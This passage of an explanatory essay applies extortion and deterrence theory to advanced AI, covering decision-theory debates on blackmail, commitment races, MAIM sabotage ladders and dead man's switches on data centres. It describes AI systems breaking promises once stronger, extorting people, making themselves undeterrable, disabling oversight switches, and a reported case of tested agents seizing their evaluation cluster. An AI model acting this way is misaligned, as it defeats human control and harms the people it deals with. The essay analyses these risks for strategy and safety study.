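He does need to know that she has really done it and has no second button. For AI, this means checking that the known systems can't or won't do the harm, and that no powerful systems are hidden elsewhere. The second check might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. A system could also use general scientific research to invent a new weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits. Making an AI system's behaviour permanent would also be dangerous, because people might need to correct mistakes in it.

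Patell and Guest also suggest more modest steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave. They doubt that any one measure would be enough, but think several together might be. Partial reassurance could be enough to prevent a war if rivals are unsure that the United States will ever gain such an advantage, or expect it to be temporary.

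Extortion also has a timing problem. If Alice destroys the button before Bob gives in, he no longer has a reason to, but if he gives in first, he has to trust her to destroy it. They can reduce the risk by exchanging in small steps, so that neither gains much by cheating at any one step. This works for money or territory but not for a concession that gives the stronger side a decisive advantage all at once.

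*AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* argues that a superintelligence would not honour a deal it made when it was weaker. The essay imagines a young AI system, indifferent to people, that offers them a share of the universe if they let it grow. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website accompanying a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

Humans often keep promises even when nothing forces them to. The essay attributes this to our ancestors' repeated dealings with the same people, which made an instinctive dislike of cheating useful. Training an AI system is a different process and may not produce the same instinct. Humans have also often broken promises once they became much stronger than the other side, as when Europeans broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist. A superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its promise, because nobody could punish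 it for breaking it.

Some AI systems could perhaps bind themselves, but people would still have to tell them apart from those that were lying or mistaken about their own future behaviour. The essay compares this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 and a broken one is worth nothing. The buyer should pay if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. But sellers who can tell which buyers know nothing about cars will bring those buyers the broken ones. An AI system could offer tools for checking its honesty, but people would then have to work out whether the tools could be trusted.

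This argument is theoretical, and parts of it are open to dispute. Developers might succeed in training a system to value honesty in a way that lasts. Thompson's patient system would also have a selfish reason to keep some bargains, as long as human output was worth having. And the essay's deal requires the system to hand over a large share of its resources, while an assurance may require only that it do no harm. That is easier to honour, though the system would still have to leave people land and energy.

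The If Anyone Builds It essay accepts that weaker AI systems may keep their deals, but compares their promises to those a four-year-old makes, which few people feel bound by as adults. A system that still needs people to run its data centres might therefore keep a deal for the next month but not for the next decade. The most dangerous concession a target can make is one that helps the system stop needing them, because that need is the main reason to expect it to keep the deal.

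## Refusing, and giving in only some of the time

A target has enough reason to refuse if giving in would only bring another demand, or if the harm would come anyway. Threateners choose their victims and may leave a known refuser alone, which is an argument for refusing even when a single small concession would end the matter.

### The case for always refusing

The argument has three steps:

1. Alice can predict, at least roughly, what Bob will do if she threatens him.
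2. She makes a threat only if she expects to gain by it.
3. She gains nothing by threatening someone who refuses, so if she predicts a refusal, she doesn't threaten him.

The original inequality leaves this benefit out, so Bob needs two more probabilities to compare policies. Let t_pay be the chance that someone threatens him if he is known to pay, and t_ref the chance if he is known to refuse. Refusing is the better policy if

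**t_ref × p_r × H < t_pay × (D + F + p_c × H).**

Suppose every known payer receives a threat, Alice always does what she says, and nobody makes further demands. Paying loses Bob $1,000, while refusing loses him $10,000 whenever he is threatened. Refusing is therefore the better policy if fewer than 10% of known refusers receive a threat. If Alice could do $1,000,000 of damage, the limit would fall to 0.1%. The larger the harm is compared with the demand, the more reliably a reputation for refusing has to prevent threats for refusing to be worthwhile.

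One person's refusal is also worth more when others refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes threats as pointless in a population where nobody gives in and everyone is quick to punish extortionists. Baumann also describes an auction where several extortionists threaten the same victim, each trying to outdo the others. The victim couldn't satisfy them all, so some might carry out their threats. But he tentatively expects such auctions to work badly, because a policy of never giving in becomes more attractive as the number of potential extortionists grows.

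### Blackmail in two decision theories

Before Alice threatens him, Bob would like to be someone who refuses threats. Once she has threatened him, and he is sure she will press the button if he doesn't pay, refusing costs him $10,000 and paying costs him $1,000. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational.

Under causal decision theory, he should choose the act with the best effects. His choice can't affect whether Alice has already threatened him, so by this theory he should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a rival theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under their theory, he should ask which output of his decision procedure would have the best results, including the results of other people's predictions of that output. The paper compares a person and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048,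 although neither affects the other. It would be strange to imagine one calculator giving a different answer while the other stayed the same, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it is just as strange to imagine changing your decision without changing an accurate prediction of it.

They apply this to a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish the information unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are perfect. The program sends the victim a letter. Should the victim pay?

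A victim who follows causal decision theory pays because she reasons that the program is already running. A victim who follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news, also pays. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she can safely blackmail both. Either victim would have been glad to pay beforehand for a way to commit herself to refusing.

A victim who follows functional decision theory refuses to pay, even after receiving the letter. She reasons that if her procedure leads to paying, she gets the letter and loses $1,000, whereas if it leads to refusing, the blackmailer predicts this and never sends the letter.

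The theory doesn't recommend refusing in every case. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay 0.09% of the time. Refusers then lose $900 on average, which is less than $1,000, so Yudkowsky and Soares would have the victim refuse even though she knows she is one of the unlucky ones. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusers would lose $1,100 on average and she should pay. (The paper prints 0.011%, which looks like a slip, because the break-even point is 0.1%.)

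A predictor can sometimes extract money without being able to do any harm. Suppose there is a rumour that a woman's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and writes to her only if either the house is sound and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she won't pay. Under evidential decision theory she should pay, because paying would be evidence that the house is sound. She should refuse under both causal and functional decision theory, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. In the original inequality, this means p_r and p_c are equal.

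### Choosing a policy in advance

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) had earlier described a similar blackmail problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A researcher can release a virus that will cost both the researcher and a wealthy AI system at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million within a day. The researcher can predict the system perfectly and will release the virus only if the system is going to pay. Causal decision theory recommends paying once the virus is out, although it would also recommend building a system that refuses.

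Updateless decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein credit to Wei Dai, avoids this conflict. A system using it chooses a policy that specifies what to do after every possible observation, then follows that policy whatever happens. The best policy includes refusing if the virus appears, so the system refuses when it does.

A system following causal decision theory can't always get the same result by binding itself in advance, because by its reasoning, binding helps only against people who make their predictions afterwards. Suppose the researcher stole a copy of the system's original code before it decided whether to bind itself. The system reasons that nothing it does now can change how the stolen copy behaves. If the copy would pay, the researcher will release the virus, and the system will then lose $50 million more by refusing than by paying. It might therefore spend up to $49 million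 to avoid being bound.

People could face a similar problem with an AI system that had learned from decades of records how they respond to threats. A new law against giving in wouldn't change those records, so it would deter the system only if the system learned of the law and expected people to obey it.

### When the threat comes anyway

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls the theory's advice about blackmail "insane". In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer wants a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. You are certain you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing won't discourage anyone else. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but occasionally makes mistakes. Functional decision theory says to refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies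 that you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

The theory gives this advice only if the blackmailer very reliably avoids threatening people who would refuse. If the demand is for $1 and being ruined is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the theory recommends refusing only if fewer than one refuser in a million receives the demand. But the objection is that the person in Schwarz's example loses everything to save a dollar, and that doesn't depend on how rare such cases are.

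William MacAskill makes the same kind of objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You have to take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted you would take the right box, and she left a note saying so. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. Functional decision theory implies that you should take the left box, because people who would take it almost always find it empty. MacAskill thinks that any plausible theory should recommend the better outcome when you know for certain what each choice will bring. Nobody in his example makes a threat, but a refuser who receives a blackmail letter is in much the same position.

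Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the unlucky person does badly, but they care about how well a theory's followers do on average, including the refusers who never receive a letter. Schwarz grants that, in a world like ours, purely selfish people might do better over a lifetime by following functional decision theory. But he thinks it is more appropriate to test a theory by how well people do in the situations they actually face, however they got into them. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear whether they are judging acts, people or ways of making decisions. The difference matters because a good policy can require a terrible act.

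Functional decision theory's advice may also depend on how the adversary predicts the victim's choice. MacAskill points out that somebody could predict your choice without modelling your reasoning, perhaps because Scottish people tend to choose one way and English people another. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats this as a mere correlation and gives the same advice as causal decision theory. A ransomware gang may know only that hospitals usually pay, and then a hospital that follows functional decision theory has no special reason to refuse. Paying could still encourage later attacks, but that is an ordinary effect of paying, which F already includes when the later attacks are on the same hospital.

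The theory is also incomplete. Applying it requires working out what would happen if a mathematical function gave a different output from the one it actually gives. Yudkowsky and Soares call this an open problem, and Schwarz doubts that anyone has a good way to do it, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood.

Schwarz suggests that changing what a person cares about can also make them refuse. Suppose Bob is so proud that submitting to Alice would feel as bad as losing another $9,500. Paying would then be as bad for him as losing $10,500, so he should also refuse according to causal decision theory. If Alice knows how proud he is, she will leave him alone.

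These writers mostly agree that a reputation for refusing can prevent threats, but they disagree about what to do when it fails. For a modest threat, a government can avoid much of the philosophical problem by passing a law beforehand that leaves officials no choice but to refuse. Keeping to such a law is harder to defend when refusing means that everyone dies. Nobody would be left for the refusal to protect, so the only argument for it would be that the policy had made the threat unlikely in the first place.

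### When the threatener is much stronger

The case for refusing assumes that a threatener gains nothing by threatening a refuser. A much stronger party might gain in several ways.

**It may make an example of the target.** With ten more people to threaten, Alice gained a net $500 by pressing the button, so she would threaten Bob even if she were certain he would refuse. His refusal protects him only if she knows the other ten would refuse too, because then punishing him would not make them give in. Tax collection is similar, although most people consider it legitimate. A state would prosecute a single citizen who never paid taxes, even if the trial cost more than the tax, because millions of other taxpayers are watching.

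**The adversary may want to do the harm anyway.** A policy of refusing has no effect on a party that is going to destroy the target's land to build on it. What sounds like a threat is then a warning, and the target should fall back on the original inequality. But this gives threateners a reason to look as if they can't be deterred. They can send a messenger who has no authority to negotiate, or rewrite their own goals, like the AI system that Miller and colleagues imagine. If a party makes itself impossible to deter because it expects targets to give in, giving in encourages it to do the same again. People dealing with a far more capable AI system might not be able to find out whether it had done this or had wanted to do the harm all along.

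**It may threaten everyone at once.** Suppose Alice can't tell who will pay, so she threatens 100 people. If 99 refuse and one pays, she gains $1,000 and has to carry out 99 threats. She profits if carrying out each threat costs her less than about $10. A threatener that can do harm for almost no money doesn't need to predict who will pay, so even a well-known refuser may get a demand.

**It may commit itself first.** Alice can bind herself with her $600 deposit, and Bob can bind himself by signing a contract to forfeit $9,500 if he ever pays. Baumann mentions this kind of tactic, where a target deliberately makes giving in more expensive. The outcome depends on who learns of the other's commitment in time.

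| Commitments | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Bob commits first, and Alice finds out | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice commits first, and Bob finds out | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Both commit, and Alice makes her demand before either finds out | $9,500 | $0 |

Each of them wants to commit before the other does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, calls this a commitment race. He worries that the pressure to be first will lead agents to commit before they have thought carefully about what others might do. A system that can think much faster than people would have a large advantage, and could commit before anyone knew it existed.

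One answer is for Bob to respond to Alice's demand in the same way whether or not she has already committed to her threat. She then gains nothing by committing early. But Alice can be equally stubborn and decide to carry out her threats regardless of how Bob makes decisions. Baumann finds no obvious solution even if the two could read each other's code. Bob might refuse and Alice give up, or Alice might commit and Bob give in, and at first glance these outcomes are equally plausible.

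Something else would have to favour one side. Baumann suggests that an updateless agent might choose not to extort anyone because, before it knew its place in the world, it was as likely to end up a target as a threatener. This argument holds only if the agent's decision is strongly correlated with those of other agents. It might appeal to an AI system that expects to meet others as strong as itself, but a system that bases its decisions on what it already knows, and is sure it will always be the stronger party, has much less reason to accept it.

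### Who gains from better prediction

A person can benefit from facing an AI system that predicts her far better than she can predict it. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev. A person and an AI system each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person doesn't know how the AI system works, but has heard that it is very good at predicting people, so she writes down 9. The system predicts this and writes down 1, because any larger number would get it nothing.

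Baumann reports this kind of argument when he says that the worse predictor might have the advantage. Because the system can see the person's choice, she has something like the first move. By the same logic, people could commit themselves to refusing threats, and a system that saw the commitment was real wouldn't bother to threaten them.

The person wins because she has really decided to write down 9, and because the system treats her choice as fixed. Either condition could fail. The system could have a policy of punishing greedy choices, and she wouldn't know until it was too late. An accurate predictor can also tell when people are bluffing.

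Suppose ten people all announce that they will never pay Alice, but only three of them mean it. If Alice can't tell which three, she threatens all ten, collects $7,000 and spends $1,500 punishing the three who refuse. If she can tell, she threatens only the other seven, which saves her $1,500 and spares the three from punishment.

Now suppose seven of the ten mean it. If Alice can't tell which seven, threatening all ten would bring in $3,000 and cost her $3,500, so she threatens nobody. If she can predict perfectly, she threatens the three who will pay. They had been safe only because she couldn't distinguish them from the others. Better prediction therefore helps people who will really refuse and hurts people who only claim they will. Whether humanity as a whole would benefit depends on how many people and governments would really refuse.

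### Whether people can bind themselves

A computer program can sometimes show others exactly what it will do, but people can't. Someone who sincerely intends to refuse may find that she gives in when her children are in danger. Governments can also break a promise to refuse, as most of the G8 did over ransoms.

A public promise can still help by making it embarrassing to give in. Baumann's example is the American policy on ransom demands. But the penalty for giving in has to be larger than what the target would save by giving in, which for Bob is $9,000. If a threatener can kill millions of people, neither embarrassment nor a fine will make a government keep its promise.

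For very large threats, people would therefore have to give up the ability to comply. A government might divide control of its data centres among officials in several countries, so that no single leader could hand them over. Baumann suggests building up resources that an extortionist can't use, such as knowledge, instead of flexible ones such as money. These measures don't depend on anyone's courage, but they have to be in place before the threat arrives, and the threatener has to know about them and be unable to force people to reverse them. They also make it harder to change course if complying turns out to be the only way to survive.

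### Paying just rarely enough

Someone who always refuses suffers the full harm whenever a threat comes anyway. Mikhail Samin, who writes about AI risk and decision theory, has proposed giving in some of the time, but not often enough to make the threat worthwhile. His proposal builds on a rule from Yudkowsky's fiction for dividing money.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10. If the other accepts, they split it that way. Otherwise, both get nothing. A player who accepts any offer will get very low ones. A player who refuses everything below $5 gives the proposer a reason to offer $5, but gets nothing from a proposer who is stubborn or has a different idea of what is fair.

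Under Samin's rule, a player who considers $5 fair accepts an offer of $4 slightly less than 5/6 of the time. The proposer keeps $6 if the player accepts, so the proposer earns slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to offer an even split. If the offer is $1, the proposer would keep $9, so the player accepts slightly less than 5/9 of the time. In both cases the player still gets something more than half the time.

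The rule also applies to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. In Samin's version, a driver who swerves alone gets −1 and the other driver gets 5. If both swerve they each get 0, and if neither does they each get −100. They could fairly toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 2 to each of them on average. If the other driver commits to going straight, Samin would swerve 97% of the time. The other driver then gets an average of

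**0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85,**

which is less than the 2 available from the coin toss. The driver who follows the rule gets −3.97 on average. That is worse than always swerving, which gets −1, but far better than the −100 from never swerving against an opponent who won't back down.

### The rule applied to extortion

Samin doesn't give a formula for Alice's threat, but his rule leads to one. Let G be what Alice gains if Bob pays, and let *c* be what she loses by carrying out the threat. If Bob pays with probability *x*, her average gain from threatening him is

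**x × G − (1 − x) × c.**

She gets zero if she makes no threat. Threatening Bob is therefore not worthwhile for her if

**x ≤ c ÷ (G + c).**

At this limit she has no preference between threatening and not threatening, so Bob should pay slightly less often. With G at $1,000 and *c* at $500, he can pay up to a third of the time. If she threatens him anyway, he loses $1,000 a third of the time and $10,000 the other two-thirds, for an average of $7,000, compared with the $1,000 he would have lost by paying.

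| What pressing the button costs Alice | How often Bob can pay | His average loss if she threatens him anyway |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 83% | $2,500 |
| $500 | 33% | $7,000 |
| $10 | 1% | $9,911 |
| Nothing | Never | $10,000 |

The rule is lenient in Chicken because a crash would be a disaster for both drivers. It becomes a flat refusal as the threatener loses less by inflicting the harm, which is what we would expect when the threatener is much stronger. A bigger demand also pushes the rule towards refusal. If an AI system demands control of the world's data centres, G is enormous, and people could give in only a tiny fraction of the time without making the threat worthwhile.

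The formula assumes that Alice knows how often Bob pays, cares only about her average gain, and can make the threat for free. It also assumes that she always presses the button if he refuses and never does if he pays, and that neither outcome affects her dealings with anyone else. Changing these assumptions can change the answer a great deal:

- If she presses the button after only half of all refusals, a refusal costs her $250 on average, so Bob can pay at most 20% of the time. If she is always bluffing, he should never pay.
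- If making the threat costs her $100 whatever happens, the limit rises to 40%.
- If Bob can secretly make half of what he hands over worthless, G falls to $500 and the limit rises to 50%.
- If pressing the button earns her $1,000 from later victims, she gains $500 from a refusal. No probability will deter her, not even zero.

People threatened by a far more capable AI system probably wouldn't know G or *c*. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse. Refusing is the safest way to avoid rewarding threats, though it doesn't always minimize the risk of harm.

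Bob also has to choose at random in a way that Alice can't predict. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between a truly random coin and a method that only looks random to the person using it, whose result a perfect predictor could foresee. If Bob used the second kind, Alice would threaten him only when he was going to pay, and she would collect $1,000 every time. So he needs a physical source of randomness, and he should use it only after she has made the threat.

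He then has to accept the result of the draw. If the result is to refuse, he is about to lose $10,000 and will be tempted to draw again, so he needs some way to bind himself here too. For a government, this could mean letting a random draw decide whether a city is destroyed. Few voters would accept that, even if they agreed with the reasoning.

The compromise also gains Bob less than it might seem to. If known payers always receive a threat, flat refusal is better than paying as long as fewer than 10% of refusers receive one. The one-third rule raises that limit to about 14%. When pressing the button costs Alice only $10, the limit is barely above 10%. If pressing it costs her nothing, even flat refusal gives her no reason to hold back, and Bob can discourage her only by making it expensive.

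## Deterrence by the weaker side

Bob can make pressing her button worse for Alice if he can hurt her in return. This is a form of deterrence, which means preventing an action by making the actor expect to lose more than they gain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. Deterrence by punishment leaves an attacker worse off even if the attack succeeds, as sanctions might after an invasion. Deterrence by denial makes the attack more likely to fail, as sending weapons to the threatened country might.

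The target of a threat can deter it by punishment, which raises *c*, what the threatener loses by carrying it out, or by denial, which lowers H, the harm to the target. Suppose Bob moves $9,600 of his $10,000 somewhere Alice's button can't reach. He would now rather lose the remaining $400 than pay her $1,000. To get him to pay, she would have to demand less than $400, and pressing the button would still cost her $500.

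Punishment can be cheap, but it is demanding for a weak party, which must be able to reach something the threatener values, keep a weapon that still works after the attack, and be willing to use it even though doing so won't undo the damage. Denial requires less resolve but more money and time, all spent before the threat arrives, and the threatener can look for whatever the target left unprotected. MIRI adds that denial is often considered less likely to cause escalation but may not deter anyone unless the attack is almost sure to fail.

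### Bob's button

A counterthreat is the target's declared intention to retaliate if the threatener makes a threat or carries it out. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it after she presses hers, the game is equivalent to one where he has no button, but hers costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. (He would end up $1,000 in debt.)

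Alice used to do $20 of damage for every dollar she lost, and now she does only $4.40. Under the previous section's rule of paying with probability at most c ÷ (G + c), Bob can pay up to

**2,500 ÷ (1,000 + 2,500) = 5/7**

of the time without making her threat worthwhile. That is about 71%, compared with 33% before he had a button. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about $3,860 on average instead of $7,000, even though each refusal now costs him $1,000 more.

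The button helps less as the demand grows. If Alice stood to gain $100,000, Bob could pay only about 2.4% of the time. A weak party therefore needs to be able to do damage on the same scale as what the threatener wants.

Bob's counterthreat has the same weakness as Alice's original threat. Once she has destroyed his money, pressing his button costs him another $1,000 and recovers nothing. If he cares only about money, he won't press it, and Alice can work this out. Her expected cost depends on how likely she thinks he is to retaliate.

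| Chance that Bob retaliates | Alice's expected cost of carrying out the threat | How often Bob can pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500 | 33% |
| 25% | $1,000 | 50% |
| 50% | $1,500 | 60% |
| 100% | $2,500 | 71% |

Bob could leave a deposit of more than $1,000, which he forfeits if Alice presses her button and he doesn't press his. Baumann suggests that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, and someone who has just lost everything may well want revenge. But Alice can raise her own deposit in response. Her original $600 no longer makes her threat believable, so she now needs more than $2,500, which a rich threatener could easily afford.

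A weak party can also threaten a risk of disaster instead of a certain disaster. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recalls Schelling's image of two adversaries in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, because both would burn, but either can make an accident more likely. In the second row of the table, for example, Bob has a device that presses his button a quarter of the time, which adds $500 to Alice's expected cost and only $250 to his own.

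A counterthreat makes the worst possible outcome worse. If Alice and Bob both have buttons and press them, they lose $13,500 between them, compared with $10,500 if only Alice has a button and presses it. Alice might also threaten something worse if Bob retaliates, and a much stronger party can keep escalating long after a weak one has used its only weapon. Baumann warns that preparing a counterthreat may look just like preparing a threat, so Bob's button could frighten people who had no plans to harm him.

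The threatener might also destroy the target's weapon first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to build AI, includes a formula for when such a first strike is worthwhile between nuclear powers. Let π be the probability that it destroys the other side's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the smallest prize worth attacking for as

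**V\* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π.**

If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 10% chance of success is worthwhile only for a prize of at least 910. The minimum prize falls to 102 at a 50% chance and to about 12 at 90%. A weaker side may therefore gain more by hiding or protecting a modest weapon than by building a more destructive one that the enemy can easily find.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

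The best-known proposal for deterrence over AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), concerns states falling behind in a race to build AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) present it in *Superintelligence Strategy* and name it after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would still be in danger. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect, and large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. A state that understands this should expect to lose its project before finishing it, and so should not attempt it.

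The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps:

1. spying on a project's staff, messages and buildings;
2. covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them;
4. physical attacks on the same targets, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary;
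5. attacks on many data centres, or threats against things unrelated to AI.

A state could try to protect its project by building underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still bribe insiders, hack the computers or sabotage the site during construction.

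*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this kind of deterrence already exists but needs to be maintained. It recommends that states tell each other which AI projects they would attack and how, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. They should also agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

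MAIM works differently from Bob's button. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes it as pre-emption, which doesn't depend on retaliating or even on anyone knowing who was responsible. A state that fears for its survival would want to stop the project whether or not it had said so beforehand, so its announcement is closer to a warning than a threat, which makes it easier to believe.

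### The dispute over MAIM

Red lines are harder to draw for AI progress than for a nuclear attack, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable while AI improves gradually. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China should act if the United States advances towards superintelligence in small steps. Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. MIRI thinks this leaves almost no margin for error, because such research could produce a decisive advantage before rivals could respond. An earlier line would be hard to draw, since training a better programming model also tends to make it better at AI research, and developers can't predict how capable their next model will be.

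Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They also think a vague red line can still work. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. This is a fair argument about deterring one dramatic act, but it is less convincing about a series of small ones, none of which seems worth a crisis.

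The question has become more urgent. In lectures in 2026, Paul Christiano said that AI was starting to automate AI research and that capabilities would probably improve much faster within a year or two. Christiano (2026) says in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that developers should probably slow down now.

Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but these may reveal little about how close a project is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 because better algorithms had let its developers use far less computing power. A state could also attack a harmless project by mistake, for example if its rival was buying chips for an ordinary cloud service.

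The more a state fears domination by its rival, the more likely it is to sabotage a project that would have been harmless. Suppose it counts domination as a loss of 100 and the consequences of sabotage as a loss of 15. If sabotage is sure to work, the state should use it whenever it thinks the rival has more than a 15% chance of being about to succeed. At 20%, it would go ahead despite an 80% chance that the project was harmless. Its rival can do the same calculation, which gives both sides a reason to strike early.

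Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see. A state could avoid this problem by threatening visible assets, such as ordinary industry, but that is deterrence by punishment and much more likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, and that their measures would reduce both.

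Sabotage might not stop an AI project, because developers save copies of a model during training and can often return to a version from before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could move their work after an attack or train one model across many sites.

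Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest projects still depend on enormous, hot buildings and fragile supply chains. A defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that states might agree to keep their computing centralised so that all of them stay vulnerable. A state in the lead would accept this only if it feared its rivals' projects about as much as it valued its own.

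Sabotage that usually succeeds may still not deter a rival. If superintelligence would be worth 100 times what a project costs, sabotage has to stop the project more than 99% of the time to make it a bad investment. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful if it pushed a determined state towards safer methods, forced it to spend money on protection and exposed its intentions.

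A threat from the weaker state risks escalation, because the stronger state may respond with a counterthreat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals, but they argue that a known escalation ladder gives both sides more chances to stop.

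On March 1, 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran sent drones against two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Asia Times' *What Iran’s Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) says no country had deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime before. By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, Egypt Independent reported. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes the Iranian strikes as an attempt to re-establish deterrence by hurting America's allies and its technology companies.

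Amazon sites in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). But Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran failed to make the Emirates hesitate about building more. This gives some support to both sides of the dispute, since a much weaker military can put large data centres out of action for months, but the owners may carry on building anyway. None of the strikes was an attempt to stop a superintelligence project, so they are weak evidence about how a state would respond to such an attempt.

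Some writers think states could stop racing to build advanced AI without threatening each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the decision as a game in which winning the race can do the winner more harm than good, for instance if it loses control of its AI system. States that believe this have a selfish reason to accept a moratorium. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a moratorium would hold unless states could verify it and back it with force.

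### Dead man's switches

An AI system may have no cities or population to threaten, so people would need to find something else it would mind losing, most obviously its computers.

A dead man's switch is triggered when somebody stops holding it off. Some trains brake if the driver lets go of a handle. People could wire data centres to destroy their own chips unless officials in several countries confirmed every day that they were still in control. Nobody would need the courage to retaliate, and the switch would work even if an attack killed everyone who knew about it.

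Such a switch could get people a better settlement. In the earlier bargaining example, a system that has a 99% chance of winning and would lose 1 unit by fighting leaves people at most 2 units out of 100. If the switch would also destroy equipment worth 20 units to the system, people could get up to 22. If they need 20 to survive, that could be enough to keep them alive.

If the system can copy itself, much of this benefit disappears. A system that moves three-quarters of the threatened equipment's work to machines the switch can't reach has only 5 units left to lose there, and the most it would leave people falls to 7. If it doesn't care about losing individual copies, as Shulman suggests, destroying them adds nothing to its loss beyond the value of the equipment.

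**If the adversary can act first**, it can disable the switch before making any threat, or forge the daily confirmations. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation, in an incident that also involved hacking the AI company Hugging Face. Christiano says the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome or try to take over completely. The incident is a reason to keep any switch on simple equipment that no AI system can reach.

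The switch can also go off by mistake. If the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 each day, it is about 3.6% over a year and 31% over ten years. Hospitals, banks and power companies may depend on the same data centres, so people would be threatening themselves as well as the system. A group that wanted to destroy the data centres could set off the switch by stopping the officials from reporting.

### Mutual defence pledges

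Baumann suggests that potential targets could promise to help each other if anyone threatens them. Suppose Bob has three friends, each with a button like his. If all four are certain to retaliate, carrying out the threat costs Alice $8,500, and Bob can pay up to 89% of the time without making the threat worthwhile for her.

But retaliating would cost each friend $1,000 over a threat to somebody else, so each would rather leave it to the others. If Bob is sure to retaliate but each friend has only a 50% chance of doing so, Alice's expected cost falls to $5,500. That still deters her if Bob pays up to 85% of the time, so even unreliable friends help. States could make their pledges more dependable by stationing staff at each other's data centres or sharing control of the off-switches, which Hendrycks and colleagues suggest.

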